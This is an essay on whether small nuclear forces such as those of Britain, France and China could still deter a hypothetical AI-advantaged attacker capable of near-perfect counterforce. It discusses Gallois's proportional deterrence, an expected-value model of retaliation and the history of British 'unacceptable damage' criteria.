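# Minimum and Proportional Nuclear Deterrence Against an Attacker That Can Destroy Almost Every Weapon

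## Small nuclear forces and the disarming first strike

Minimum deterrence is the doctrine that a small nuclear force, able to destroy a few targets that an enemy values highly, is enough to keep that enemy from attacking. Britain, France and, for several decades, China each built an arsenal around some version of this idea. All three faced opponents with many times more weapons, and none tried to match their numbers. Their governments reasoned that a stronger state would not attack if retaliation would cause it more harm than any gain could justify.

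The reasoning depends on some of the small state's weapons surviving the enemy's attack and reaching their targets. A state with a large lead in artificial intelligence might one day prevent this by finding and destroying nearly all of a small force before it could fire, then shooting down most of the rest. Whether a small force would still deter such a state depends on how nuclear forces survive an attack.

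### Striking first and striking back

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons, along with the bases and command posts that serve them, so that the enemy cannot use them. A countervalue attack targets cities and industry. A small force can threaten a great power's cities because they are large, fixed and fragile, and a handful of warheads can wreck several of them. It has little hope of disarming a great power, because nuclear weapons are small, numerous and often hardened or hidden. Britain, for example, has about 120 warheads available for use, and Russia has 324 launchers for intercontinental missiles on land alone, so Britain could not put even one warhead on each.

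A first strike is a nuclear attack on an enemy that has not yet used its own nuclear weapons. It is a disarming first strike if the aim is to leave the enemy with nothing to fire back. A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive. Deterrence depends on the threat of a second strike, and the size of the arsenal before an attack can be a very poor guide to that threat because the attacker can greatly affect how much survives. A state with 500 warheads at two airfields could lose them all to a few missiles, while a state with 20 warheads on a submarine that nobody could find would be much harder to disarm.

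Real forces show the same gap. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the nuclear chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimate that Britain owns about 225 warheads. Of these, 105 are in storage, including retired warheads that Britain has not dismantled. The other 120 are enough to arm three submarines, but only one is at sea at any time, with about 40 warheads aboard. A surprise attack on British ports would therefore leave the prime minister with about 40 warheads for retaliation. With days or weeks of warning, Britain might get its other two armed submarines to sea and bring the figure closer to 120. The number of surviving warheads thus depends on how the war starts as well as on what the defender bought.

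Launch on warning lets a state retaliate by firing its missiles before the attacker's missiles land, so its own do not have to survive the strike. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and Russia and the United States both keep silo missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning. China appears to be developing the same capability. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. The obvious danger is that a false alarm could trigger a launch. Launch on warning also helps only a state that has missiles ready to fire and working sensors, which an attacker would have strong reason to disable first.

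### How states base their weapons

Missile silos are the easiest launchers to find, because they are concrete shafts that never move and anyone with commercial satellite pictures can count them. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) count 320 silos, spaced about three kilometres apart, in three new fields in China's northern deserts. Their hardness and their number protect them. Assigning two warheads to each of the 320 silos would take 640 warheads, more than a third of all those the United States has deployed. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) similarly argues that attacking the American silos would use up a nearly prohibitive share of an enemy's best forces, whereas without those silos an enemy could destroy bombers and submarines at their bases with relatively few weapons.

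Many modern missiles carry several warheads that can each fly to a different target, so one missile can threaten up to ten silos and an attack takes far fewer missiles. But the attacker may not know which silos are loaded, and would then have to use more warheads to hit the empty ones too. For example, the Pentagon says that China has loaded more than 100 of its new silos, while Kristensen and colleagues searched imagery from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading.

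Mobile launchers, which are heavy trucks that carry and fire a missile, rely on moving to avoid an attack. China has about 130 of them for intercontinental missiles. A truck has little protection against a nuclear blast, so an attacker who can locate one and track it until a weapon arrives will very likely destroy it. Many of these launchers sit in garages at known bases in peacetime but can disperse along roads or into tunnels in a crisis.

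China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, some at regional depots and others at a central hardened site in the Qinling mountains, so a sudden attack could catch most launchers unarmed. Kristensen and colleagues think such an attack unlikely, since a period of tension would probably come first and give China time to bring warheads and missiles together. They also conclude that even a large nuclear adversary could not stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because the launchers are in tunnels scattered across vast mountain ranges. That judgement is sound for existing sensors and weapons, but it is less clear that it would hold against much better ones.

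Aircraft on the ground are the most exposed part of a nuclear force. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, sent drones against five Russian air bases. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, count seven Tu-95 bombers destroyed at two of the bases, roughly a tenth of Russia's long-range bomber fleet. Russia has since moved most of its Tu-95s to a base in the far east and scattered its other bombers. Aircraft can spread out over many airfields, take off on warning and turn back if the warning proves false. But they need runways and often tanker aircraft, and they or their missiles must get through air defences.

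The remaining option is submarines, which every state that wants a small force to survive chooses. A missile submarine patrols a very large volume of water, and its security depends almost entirely on the enemy not knowing where it is. The first states to send nuclear missiles to sea argued that submarines were relatively invulnerable to surprise attack. In port, however, a submarine is a large, easily damaged target at a known pier. Protection at sea also varies between navies. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first of China's current missile submarines were about a hundred times louder than the quietest American and Russian ones, though later boats are probably better.

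A submarine also has to be within range of its target. China's newest submarine-launched missile can reach the north-western part of the continental United States from waters off northern China. It can't reach any part of the continental United States from the South China Sea, where the submarines have their main base, so a submarine could survive a war there and still be unable to hit the American mainland.

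Submarines also concentrate risk. A fully loaded French boat carries about 80 warheads and a British one on patrol about 40, and a single torpedo could sink either. Each fleet has four boats, one of which is always in overhaul, so there is little spare capacity. British patrols reportedly lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s. Recent patrols have lasted 150 to 200 days because repairs to the other boats have fallen behind.

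### The arsenals in 2026

The warhead and launcher figures in this table are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Deployed" covers warheads mounted on missiles or held at bases with operational forces.

| State | Warheads in stockpile | Of which deployed | Launch platforms | Missile submarines | Normally at sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 225 | 120 | 64 submarine missile tubes | 4 | 1 |
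| France | 290 | 280 | 64 submarine missile tubes; 50 aircraft | 4 | At least 1 |
| China | 620 | About 34 | 475 intercontinental and 300 intermediate-range land launchers; 72 submarine missile tubes; 20 bombers | 6 | 0 or 1 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 intercontinental land missiles; 280 submarine missile tubes; 65 bombers | 14 | 8 to 10 |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 intercontinental land launchers; 208 submarine missile tubes; 60 bombers | 13 | No reliable public figure |

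The stockpile figures exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. They include shorter-range weapons (nearly 1,800 Russian and about 200 American), but the table omits the launchers for those weapons.

The evidence for the last column is weaker than for the others. The American figure comes from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. France has kept at least one boat on patrol since the early 1970s. The Pentagon describes Chinese patrols as "near-continuous", but satellite pictures from 8 March 2026 show all six Chinese boats in port, four at their base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard. *Russia's May 2026 Nuclear Exercise* (Schneider, 2026) reports that eight Russian missile submarines took part in one large exercise. That gives some idea of how many Russia can muster for an event planned in advance, but is a poor guide to an ordinary week.

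All of these numbers are getting harder to check. Britain stopped giving figures in 2021, when it also raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads. France stopped in March 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron announced an increase of unstated size, according to *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. The treaty under which Russia and the United States used to exchange data expired in February 2026. China has never published the size of its arsenal, and its total is probably the least certain of the five, because Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to the new silos.

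Even allowing for large errors in its figures, the table shows why a disarming strike is a more pressing problem for small forces. If an attacker destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's deployed warheads, about 180 would remain, more than Britain could fire under the best conditions. The same success rate against Britain's 120 would leave 12.

### Near-perfect counterforce

Near-perfect counterforce here means a first strike, backed by missile defences, that the attacker expects to stop all or all but a handful of the defender's warheads. The definition includes defences because they work best against a force that a first strike has already reduced. A system able to intercept 20 warheads would make little difference to an attack by 600, but if a first strike had cut those 600 to 20, the same system might stop every one. The definition refers to what the attacker expects because the attacker has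 to decide whether to strike based on an estimate, which may be wrong.

"All but a handful" also means different things for different forces. If an attacker stopped 99 per cent of China's 620 warheads, about six would get through. But the one British submarine at sea carries up to 40 warheads, and an attacker would either sink it before it fired or face all of them, minus any its defences intercepted.

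An AI-advantaged attacker is a nuclear-armed state whose lead in AI gives it much better sensors, weapons and defences than the defender has. Such a state is hypothetical, though one may emerge before long given how fast AI is improving. No state today has a near-perfect counterforce capability against any of the five arsenals in the table. No state has shown that it can track every submarine on patrol or every truck in a mountain tunnel, and even the United States does not intend its national missile defence to stop a Chinese attack. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to build AI into their conventional forces and nuclear command systems. However, Kristensen and Korda assume that its main uses in nuclear command so far are supporting ones, such as predicting maintenance needs, running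 training simulators and routine monitoring.

How much such an attacker would change depends on what the defender's weapons are for. People often confuse three relevant ideas. Minimum deterrence requires only that enough weapons survive to destroy a few highly valued targets. *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Inventory* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2025) describes the British force as a "minimal deterrent". Proportional deterrence is the doctrine that a weak state deters a strong one if the damage it can inflict outweighs what the strong one would gain by attacking it. Mutual assured destruction is a condition in which each of two states could destroy the other's society even after absorbing the heaviest first strike the other could deliver.

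A state that relies on mutual assured destruction probably needs hundreds of warheads to survive a first strike. Proportional deterrence has no fixed requirement, because the damage a state must be able to inflict increases with what the attacker stands to gain. A few surviving warheads might be too few to deter an attacker that would gain a great deal from conquering the state, but plenty to deter a limited attack over something minor.

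This leaves two questions about Britain, France, China and any other state with a small force. How many warheads would have to survive a first strike to deter an attacker with an AI advantage? And if a state can no longer count on that many surviving, does its arsenal lose all its value, or does it still prevent some attacks?

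## Gallois's argument that the weak can deter the strong

The French air force officer Pierre-Marie Gallois made the most influential early case for a small nuclear force. He had flown in British heavy bombers during the Second World War, and in 1953 and 1954 he belonged to the New Approach Group, a planning team at NATO's military headquarters. According to Le Rubicon's *Défense européenne, vers la fin d'une dissuasion française chimiquement pure* (2024), the group proposed using nuclear weapons early and on a massive scale to offset the Soviet bloc's larger armies. Gallois's superior there, the American general Lauris Norstad, encouraged him to explain this strategy to French politicians.

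On the evening of 2 April 1956, Gallois took about 20 kilograms of secret NATO documents to a Paris hotel and briefed Charles de Gaulle, France's wartime leader, who was then out of office, until about two in the morning. Norstad had hoped the briefing would win support for NATO's strategy, but de Gaulle returned to power in 1958 and built a nuclear force that answered to Paris alone. Earlier governments had already been preparing the option of a French bomb since the start of the decade, and Guy Mollet, a premier whom Gallois also briefed, signed a directive in October 1956 to develop the industry a bomb would need. Gallois added a reason to think that a French force could deter an opponent as strong as the Soviet Union.

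Gallois (1960) published that reasoning in *Stratégie de l'âge nucléaire*. Its English edition, *The Balance of Terror*, has a foreword by the political scientist Raymond Aron, who nevertheless became one of the argument's best-known critics.

### The equalizing power of the atom

*La disuasión con medios nucleares*, Galdon Domenech's summary of Gallois's system, explains that a force's destructive capacity is the power of each weapon multiplied by the number of aircraft or missiles available to deliver it. Before 1945 each weapon did little damage, so a state needed thousands of aircraft, and the factories and population to keep replacing them. Gallois (1962) illustrates the change in *Conséquences stratégiques et politiques de l'existence d'armes de destruction massive*, noting that British bombers flew 21,000 sorties over four years to destroy Cologne, while a single aircraft destroyed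 Hiroshima.

Defences also became much less useful, because they now had to stop nearly everything to be worth much. German defences shot down about 5 per cent of the British bombers on an average raid, which was enough to turn the bombing into a slow war of attrition. Gallois supposed that 50 hydrogen bombs could destroy a country the size of Germany. A defence that stopped half of all incoming missiles, ten times the German rate, would only force the attacker to launch 100 instead of 50.

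Gallois called the result the equalizing power of the atom. An army of 100 divisions would probably beat an army of 50, but nobody could say that a state with 100 nuclear missiles would come out ahead by attacking a state with 50. A French admiral, Raoul Castex, had already published an early version of the idea in October 1945. Gallois accepted that the equality was limited, since a small state that fired at a great power might destroy about twenty large cities and reduce its enemy's strength by 10 or 20 per cent, while losing 80 or 90 per cent of its own. He thought this imbalance did not matter, because the great power would decide whether to attack by looking at its own losses, which it could not undo by destroying the small state.

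The other half of Gallois's argument was that the threat needed to deter an attacker depends on what the attacker would gain. He reasoned that the United States was the main obstacle to Soviet domination of the world, so the Soviet Union might accept terrible losses to remove it. The United States therefore had to be able to destroy the Soviet Union outright. Most other countries were worth far less to an attacker, so a far smaller threat could protect them. Gallois gave the example of Switzerland. With a few atomic weapons, it could do the Soviet Union more damage than Swiss territory was worth, and the Soviet Union would have to rebuild while the United States moved ahead. He called this *dissuasion proportionnée*, or proportional deterrence.

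Gallois also described a way to apply the rule inside NATO. The United States would supply an ally with nuclear weapons in proportion to the value the Soviet Union probably placed on that ally. Washington would keep joint control in peacetime and publish the general conditions under which it would give up that control. According to Gallois, the idea failed because the Americans did not want to spread nuclear weapons so widely and many allies disliked leaving their fate to another government.

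### From equal damage to damage out of proportion

In his 1960 book, Gallois set a fairly low standard for the damage a reprisal had to do, which was to "at least cancel" the benefits the aggressor expected. *French Nuclear Forces* (Hyland, 1985) defines French doctrine in nearly the same way.

French writers soon wanted the threatened damage to be far larger than the stake, though they went on calling their doctrine "proportional". Aron had already written in 1959 of risks out of proportion with the benefits. Gallois adopted the word "incommensurable" in 1961, meaning that nuclear destruction could not be measured on the same scale as the losses of earlier wars. General André Beaufre, another leading strategist, wrote in 1963 that Soviet losses had to be disproportionate to any possible gain. De Gaulle said in 1963 that deterrence worked once an enemy saw that aggression was not worthwhile,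 but in 1964 he spoke of risks incommensurable with the benefit of conquering French soil. The government's 1972 defence White Paper repeated the stronger standard.

Part of this was probably rhetoric, since a government gains little by announcing that its retaliation would only just cancel out an invader's gains. But there is also a good reason for the stronger standard, because damage equal to the gain is enough to deter only if retaliation is certain, and no state with a small force could promise that.

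### The argument as an inequality

Let V be the stake, or what the attacker expects to gain. Let D be the damage that the attacker suffers if retaliation arrives, and p the probability, as the attacker sees it, that retaliation does arrive. On Gallois's reasoning a rational attacker holds back if

p × D > V

Suppose that the attacker values the gain at 10 and the damage at 1,000. A 1 per cent chance of retaliation then gives an expected loss of 10, equal to the gain, so any probability above 1 per cent deters. If the gain rises to 50, the threshold rises to 5 per cent. With the gain still at 10, the threshold is 10 per cent if the damage falls to 100 and 0.1 per cent if it rises to 10,000. When damage and gain are equal, even certain retaliation leaves the attacker no worse off than if it had not attacked. To deter at a probability of one half, the damage has to be more than twice the gain,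 and at 5 per cent more than twenty times.

The gain is also uncertain, so the formula in the Wikipedia article *Deterrence theory* multiplies both the benefits and the costs by their probabilities. Here V already includes the probability of the gain, so a prize worth 20 that the attacker has an even chance of seizing counts as 10. V also includes losses that the attacker hopes to avoid, so a government that expects to be attacked has more to gain from striking first than one that expects peace, even if the same territory is at stake.

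Retaliation requires that enough weapons survive the first strike, that the defender's leader decides to fire them, and that they get through the attacker's defences. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. Each assumes that the previous step has happened, so the second is the chance that the leader fires if enough weapons have survived. This table keeps the damage at 1,000 and the gain at 10. The percentages are invented to show how the terms interact.

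| Case | Survive | Fire | Arrive | p | p × D | Deters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-hidden force | 95% | 50% | 90% | 43% | 428 | Yes |
| Well-hidden force, reluctant leader | 95% | 10% | 90% | 8.6% | 86 | Yes |
| Attacker expects to find nearly everything | 5% | 50% | 90% | 2.3% | 23 | Yes |
| The same, with a reluctant leader | 5% | 10% | 90% | 0.45% | 4.5 | No |
| The same, with strong missile defences | 5% | 50% | 20% | 0.5% | 5 | No |

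Serious doubt about the leader's nerve does not change the outcome in the first two rows, but it is decisive once the attacker expects to destroy almost all the weapons. In the third row, the defender still deters the attacker, even though the attacker thinks its first strike has a 95 per cent chance of success. Results like this make Gallois's argument attractive to weak states.

The table overstates the defender's ability to deter because it assumes that any retaliation does the full 1,000 units of damage. A strike that makes survival unlikely will usually also leave fewer weapons if any do survive. If the surviving weapons in the third row could do only 100 units of damage, the expected loss would be 2.3 and the attack would look worthwhile. A lone submarine is an exception because it either survives with all its weapons or is lost with them.

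### How much Gallois asked of a small probability

Gallois argued that the enormous damage nuclear weapons could do would make up for doubt about retaliation. Even if one side had a high probability of destroying the other's weapons in advance, he wrote, the results of a misjudgement would be so severe that no government could gamble on success. He also thought that a great power that had never tested a bomb, but could show experts a credible design, would be as well protected as one that had, because betting that the bomb would fail would be too dangerous.

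To show how large D could be, Gallois cited an American civil defence exercise that simulated an attack with 263 warheads of one to ten megatons. The estimated initial losses were more than 50 million people, with another 20 million injured and three-quarters of the country's housing destroyed. When the potential damage is that large, a probability of 1 or 2 per cent is enough to protect most stakes.

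But he made his remark about a high chance of success when discussing two states with large, varied arsenals, and it applies less easily to Switzerland. Gallois never gave a figure for Switzerland's value to the Soviet Union. If conquering it had added 1 per cent to Soviet strength, and losing twenty cities had taken away 10 per cent, retaliation would have needed a probability above 10 per cent to deter. If only two of the twenty weapons had got through, the loss might have been about 1 per cent, and even certain retaliation would only have roughly cancelled the Soviet gain. A small state can therefore tolerate much less doubt about its retaliation than a superpower can, unless an attacker would gain very little by conquering it.

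Gallois's argument therefore depended on the force surviving an attack. He assumed that a defender taking what he called elementary precautions could make its weapons almost invulnerable by burying them deep underground or keeping them constantly moving in the air or under the sea. He estimated that an attacker needed 10 to 20 missiles for a 90 per cent chance of destroying one missile in a concrete silo. Attacking the 800 Minuteman missiles that the United States then planned would thus have taken 8,000 to 16,000 missiles. For submarines hidden in the oceans, the number approached infinity in theory. The defender's task was much easier, since one or two large warheads could burn a city even if they landed far from its centre.

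Gallois presented this as an argument about the technology of 1962. He wrote that better detection might one day make an attack on submarines and airborne bombers feasible, and he limited his claim about the failure of defences to the rest of that decade. In a footnote he added that effective missile defences would make proportional deterrence harder, because a small state would need more missiles or more advanced ones that could defeat the defences. His argument therefore depends on limits in detection and defence that an AI-advantaged attacker might overcome.

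### Vulnerability and obsolescence

Before Gallois's book appeared, the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter had attacked the idea that owning bombs is enough to deter an attack. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he argued that even many bombs might fail to deter, because one old atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy a large number of modern jets and missiles on the ground. In his view, deterrence depended on being able to launch a second strike. In the early 1960s, Aron made a similar case against the French force. He doubted that it could survive a Soviet first strike, and thought that whatever remained might do too little damage to impress a superpower.

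Gallois had a reasonable answer to the point about damage, which was that the damage the force could do had to outweigh only the value of France. To address vulnerability, he had described weapons that were buried or always moving, but France began in 1964 with Mirage IV bombers based at airfields, the kind of target that Wohlstetter had in mind. Until French submarines began their patrols, Aron's objection was a strong one against the real force, whatever its merits against the theory.

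In a speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, called small independent nuclear forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". He also warned that a small, vulnerable force might invite a pre-emptive attack in a crisis, because the stronger state would have a reason and the means to destroy it.

McNamara was right about obsolescence in the case of silos. Gallois's estimate that an attacker would need 10 or 20 missiles to destroy one assumed that missiles were inaccurate and that errors in locating targets could reach several hundred metres. Galdon Domenech later gave the typical miss as about 100 metres at a range of 10,000 kilometres and treated this accuracy as an advantage for small states, which could do more damage with fewer weapons. But accuracy helps an attacker much more, because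 it makes silos easier to hit, while cities were always easy targets. Greater accuracy and multiple warheads reversed the ratio that had favoured the defender, although submarines have remained much less vulnerable than silos.

Gallois had complained earlier in 1962 of a double standard. American strategists, including Wohlstetter, held that only nuclear weapons could guarantee American territory, yet told Europeans that their own nuclear forces would be dangerous and useless. The complaint has some merit as a political point, but it does not address the military objection that a poorer state with fewer bases and weapons would find it harder to build a force that could survive an attack.

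### Retaliation as suicide

McNamara's objection about credibility concerns the decision to fire, which is the middle term of p. A small state that destroyed several Soviet cities could expect the Soviet Union to destroy it in return. Its leader would therefore have a strong reason not to retaliate, and an attacker who understood this might discount the threat.

Gallois replied that a small state had no better means of defence, since a great power that met stiff conventional resistance could use nuclear weapons to break it. He added that the United States faced the same problem, because its own officials admitted that a Soviet attack would kill more than three-quarters of Americans. He also argued that deterrence depended on the calculation of the attacker, who would suffer the damage whatever happened to the defender.

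None of these arguments shows that the leader would fire. The lack of an alternative is a reason to own nuclear weapons, but not to use them once deterrence has failed. The comparison with the United States shows that large states have the same problem. The attacker's calculation depends partly on whether it thinks the leader would fire.

Gallois's argument was stronger when he compared France's threat with America's promise to protect France. He cited Christian Herter, the new American secretary of state, who told a senator in April 1959 in substance that he could not imagine a president using nuclear weapons unless the safety of the American people was itself at stake. A French president would surely be more likely than an American one to use nuclear weapons to defend France, so the French threat is more credible, though it could still be quite weak.

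French officials did not treat firing as automatic in every case. In private, de Gaulle avoided promising that France would answer a conventional invasion as it would a nuclear attack. In 1969 the chief of staff, Michel Fourquet, rejected an "all or nothing" approach, and France developed shorter-range nuclear weapons to give the president an option between surrendering and destroying Soviet cities. Some French strategists also argued that the Soviet Union might not answer a French strike in kind, because doing so would destroy the country it wanted to take. Firing would then be less suicidal, but the Soviet Union would have to show great restraint after losing several cities.

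Whether a leader would retaliate also depends on the kind of attack. A nuclear strike that had already killed millions of people would leave a leader with little to protect and strong reasons for revenge. Retaliating would be harder after a strike that destroyed the weapons but left the cities standing, because the attacker could still threaten the cities. France argued that destroying its silo missiles on the Plateau d'Albion, a thinly populated area in the south-east, would take so many nuclear explosions that it would treat the strike as an attack on the nation and respond in full. This argument is much weaker against an attacker precise enough to disable the silos with few casualties.

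Even so, an attacker could hardly be sure that a leader would not fire. Leaders under attack may act from anger or duty, or because they believe more strikes are coming. Suppose retaliation would do damage of 1,000 and the attacker stands to gain 10. If the weapons are certain to survive and arrive, a 2 per cent chance that the leader fires is enough to deter the attack. If survival and arrival together have only a 5 per cent chance, the chance of firing has to exceed 20 per cent. The suicide objection is therefore fairly weak when the force is secure and much stronger when the attacker expects to destroy almost all of it.

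### Where expected value fits leaders badly

Gallois admitted that his argument required "a certain rationality" from governments. He thought he could safely assume this because leaders had begun to understand what nuclear weapons did, and because the penalty would be immediate. But a leader can be rational and still not behave as p × D > V predicts.

In expected-value terms, a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is no worse than a certain loss of 10. Most leaders would probably find the gamble much worse, since the loss could include their capital, their government and their own lives, and nobody could undo it. For such leaders, the true threshold is lower than the one in the formula, so a small force deters them better than the formula would predict.

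Leaders who expect to lose something vital anyway can err by taking too much risk. Japan's government attacked the United States in December 1941 knowing that it would probably lose a long war, because it saw the alternative as a slow defeat. A high V accounts for some of this, but desperate people also seem to accept gambles they would refuse if comfortable. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, John F. Kennedy accepted a risk of war that he later put at between one in three and even. Earlier that year, Gallois had written as if far smaller risks would stop one nuclear power from forcing a confrontation with another.

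The word "incommensurable" is a problem here too, because if nuclear damage had no common measure with any gain, any probability above zero would deter any attack, and one unreliable bomb would protect a country as well as a fleet of submarines would. No nuclear state has planned its forces that way. In practice, governments set D at a large but finite level and try to keep p well above zero.

A leader also has no record of past nuclear wars from which to estimate p. A general briefing an attacking government may put the chance of retaliation at 1 per cent when an honest range would run from almost zero to 20 per cent. One politician may take 1 per cent to mean that the attack will work, while another may think only of the cities at risk. The decision to fire is especially hard to predict because it depends on one person in circumstances that nobody has experienced. Diploweb's *Nuclear deterrence*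 lists misjudging an opponent's determination among the ways a conventional war could become nuclear. An attacker that wrongly put the chance of firing at zero would strike even when the formula, with the right numbers, would have shown that it should not.

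## How Britain decided how much damage was enough

Gallois held that a reprisal only had to do the attacker more harm than the attack was worth, but a government buying bombers or submarines needs a number. Between 1955 and 1982, British officials tried several times to work out how much of the Soviet Union they had to be able to destroy. They called this level of destruction "unacceptable damage", meaning damage that the Soviets would think outweighed any gain. *Unacceptable Damage* (Ainslie, 2013) traces these attempts through the Ministry of Defence's archived files. Ainslie campaigned against British nuclear weapons, but he quotes the files at length and they support most of his conclusions. Censors have removed some passages, so he pieced together parts of the story from stray references.

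### From hundreds of warheads to fifteen cities

Early in the Cold War, British planners aimed at every Soviet town with more than 100,000 people. According to Thin Pinstriped Line's *Early Cold War British Nuclear Targeting Planning* (2026), they believed these towns held a high proportion of the Communist Party officials who ran the country. They also expected that losing Moscow would make the Soviet Union much less able to plan and fight a war.

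In January 1956 Lord Mountbatten, the head of the Royal Navy, set up a research group from all three services, later named the Joint Inter-Service Group for the Study of All-out War (JIGSAW). Its central idea was "breakdown", the point at which a city or country stops functioning. Breakdown comes well before most people are dead, because an attack affects many more people than it kills or injures. After studying the bombing of Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan in the Second World War, the group concluded that destroying 30 to 50 per cent of a city's buildings would affect everyone in it. A whole country would break down once an attack had affected half its people, or three-quarters of its city dwellers.

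JIGSAW then estimated how many one-megaton warheads this would take. Britain would have to detonate 300 to 500 to affect three-quarters of the Soviet urban population. If affecting half was enough, 100 to 200 might do. A separate study of the Leningrad region found that eight warheads would cause breakdown there, which implied at least 150 to 200 for the whole country. Another of the group's estimates was 17,670. These estimates were too far apart for a government to use in deciding what size of force to buy, and the ministry never tried to build one on the scale that JIGSAW's figures implied.

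In 1959 a committee of officials, the British Nuclear Deterrent Study Group, looked for a lower level of damage that would be enough. A defence scientist wrote in 1967 that its members had weighed JIGSAW's "quasi-scientific" figures against a common view that no sensible Soviet government would trade Moscow, or perhaps Leningrad, for any territory. The group picked 40 cities and asked JIGSAW to model the attack. The attack would take 44 one-megaton weapons, with four on Moscow, two on Leningrad and one on each of the other 38 cities, and would kill 38 million people.

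The committee's chairman, Sir Robert Scott, thought that 40 cities was too many and that his colleagues had chosen the number arbitrarily. He proposed 10. The Royal Air Force, whose bombers then carried the weapons, thought 10 was too few, while the Treasury wanted a low number to save money. Ministers settled on 15. Ainslie's account mentions no evidence that losing 15 cities would deter the Soviet government but losing 10 would not.

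### Five cities or twenty

The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, tried a more systematic approach in 1962. It ranked Soviet cities by giving them points for population, government offices, economic importance, military command posts and telecommunications. It deliberately ignored psychological and political factors, although these largely determined how much loss Soviet leaders would accept.

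The committee judged that the destruction of 20 major Soviet cities would be an unacceptable blow in itself. It also considered it reasonable to think that the certain loss of the five largest, including Moscow, would be enough, because this would leave the Soviet Union at an unacceptable disadvantage against the United States. Officials came to call the five-city standard the "Moscow criterion", and it remained in force until 1972.

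The five-city threshold is lower because the Soviet Union also had to worry about falling behind the United States. Britain only had to threaten enough damage to put the United States ahead, rather than enough to ruin the Soviet Union. This lets a small force deter more, but only against an attacker with a close and hostile rival. A state that could lose five cities and still dominate every other country would have less to fear.

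A target of five cities also suited the weapon Britain was about to buy. In December 1962 the United States agreed to supply Polaris, a missile launched from submarines, after cancelling an air-launched missile that Britain had been counting on. By 1965 the ministry expected one submarine to destroy Moscow, Leningrad and five or six other cities. Destroying 20 would take two submarines on patrol. In 1964 the head of the navy used the 20-city threshold to argue for a fifth boat, which would have allowed the navy to keep two on patrol at all times, but the government built four. The navy planned instead to have a second boat ready to sail at 48 hours' notice.

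Officials had some doubts about the lower standard. In 1969 they wrote that one submarine, able to destroy seven to ten cities, gave Britain a deterrent "of some significance", but that the margin was narrow and a threat to 20 cities would be more convincing.

### Aiming where the defences were

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was improving the radars and interceptor missiles that protected Moscow. British officials expected that in the second half of the decade a single submarine would no longer be able to cause breakdown there. They could pay to get through the defences or decide that threatening other cities was enough.

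Hermann Bondi, the ministry's chief scientific adviser, leaned towards targeting other cities. In 1971 he supposed that if Britain was defending only itself, the loss of Riga or Odessa might be enough. To protect West Germany as well, Britain would need either a serious chance of destroying Moscow or a high probability of destroying Murmansk, Kharkov and Kiev together. Bondi's reasoning was very close to Gallois's. He wanted a bigger threat when the stake was bigger, and he accepted a lower probability of hitting a very valuable target in place of a higher probability of hitting lesser ones.

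One colleague asked whether Bondi would want to explain to the French that Britain had designed its force to have a 50 per cent chance of destroying Riga. Another doubted that losing a couple of its western cities would change the Soviet Union's standing against the United States. Bondi rewrote the paper to say that a severe threat to major cities other than Moscow "may be enough", and that a serious threat to Moscow certainly would be enough.

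In April 1972 the chiefs of staff took the opposite view. They reasoned that the Soviet Union had put its defences around the places it valued most, so a force that could penetrate those defences could, by definition, strike something the Soviet leaders considered vital. They called this the "penetrability" criterion, and it no longer specified a number of cities. They conceded that an attack on undefended targets might also be sufficient, but said this would be hard to prove or quantify.

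The argument shows that Moscow mattered a great deal to the Soviet leadership, which few people doubted, but not that the leadership would have accepted the loss of several other cities to conquer Britain. It also meant that the Soviet Union could raise the minimum force Britain needed by building more defences, even though Britain was worth no more to it than before. Britain responded to those defences by developing Chevaline, an upgrade to Polaris that used decoys and did not enter service until 1982.

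Until then the ministry had to lower its standard for much of the time. From 1976 it could guarantee the required damage to Moscow only with two submarines at sea. That March Field Marshal Lord Carver, the chief of the defence staff, recommended either aiming at Moscow from the Mediterranean or switching to 10 other cities. By June the ministry had proposed that five of the 10 would be enough. Michael Quinlan, the official who did most to shape British nuclear policy in this period, accepted leaving out Moscow only as a temporary arrangement. He thought the Soviet Union would view a gap that Britain was visibly working to close very differently from a permanent one.

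The ministry also changed what it meant by destroying a city. In the early 1970s it assumed that a city would break down if an attack severely damaged half the buildings and killed half the people. By 1978 it had lowered both figures to 40 per cent.

### The Duff-Mason options

In October 1977 two senior ministers challenged the Moscow criterion. David Owen, the foreign secretary, did not think Britain needed to be able to destroy Moscow, and Denis Healey, the chancellor, argued that if Owen was right, the government should cancel Chevaline. The prime minister, James Callaghan, agreed to a study, which officials turned into a study of what a successor to Polaris should be able to do. Sir Antony Duff of the Foreign Office led the work on damage criteria, and Ronald Mason, who had replaced Bondi as scientific adviser, led the work on weapons. Their combined report of 1978 is known as Duff-Mason.

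Duff's group considered two tests of unacceptable damage. The first was the proportional standard, with V as the value of Britain: the destruction had to outweigh what the Soviet Union would gain by removing Britain from the international scene or seizing its resources. The second required enough destruction to undermine the Soviet Union's ability to compete with the United States and China for a considerable period. This was the intelligence committee's 1962 idea with a second rival added. The group explained in detail how it calculated the breakdown of one city, but not how it chose the number of cities. Ainslie thinks it probably took the number from earlier proposals.

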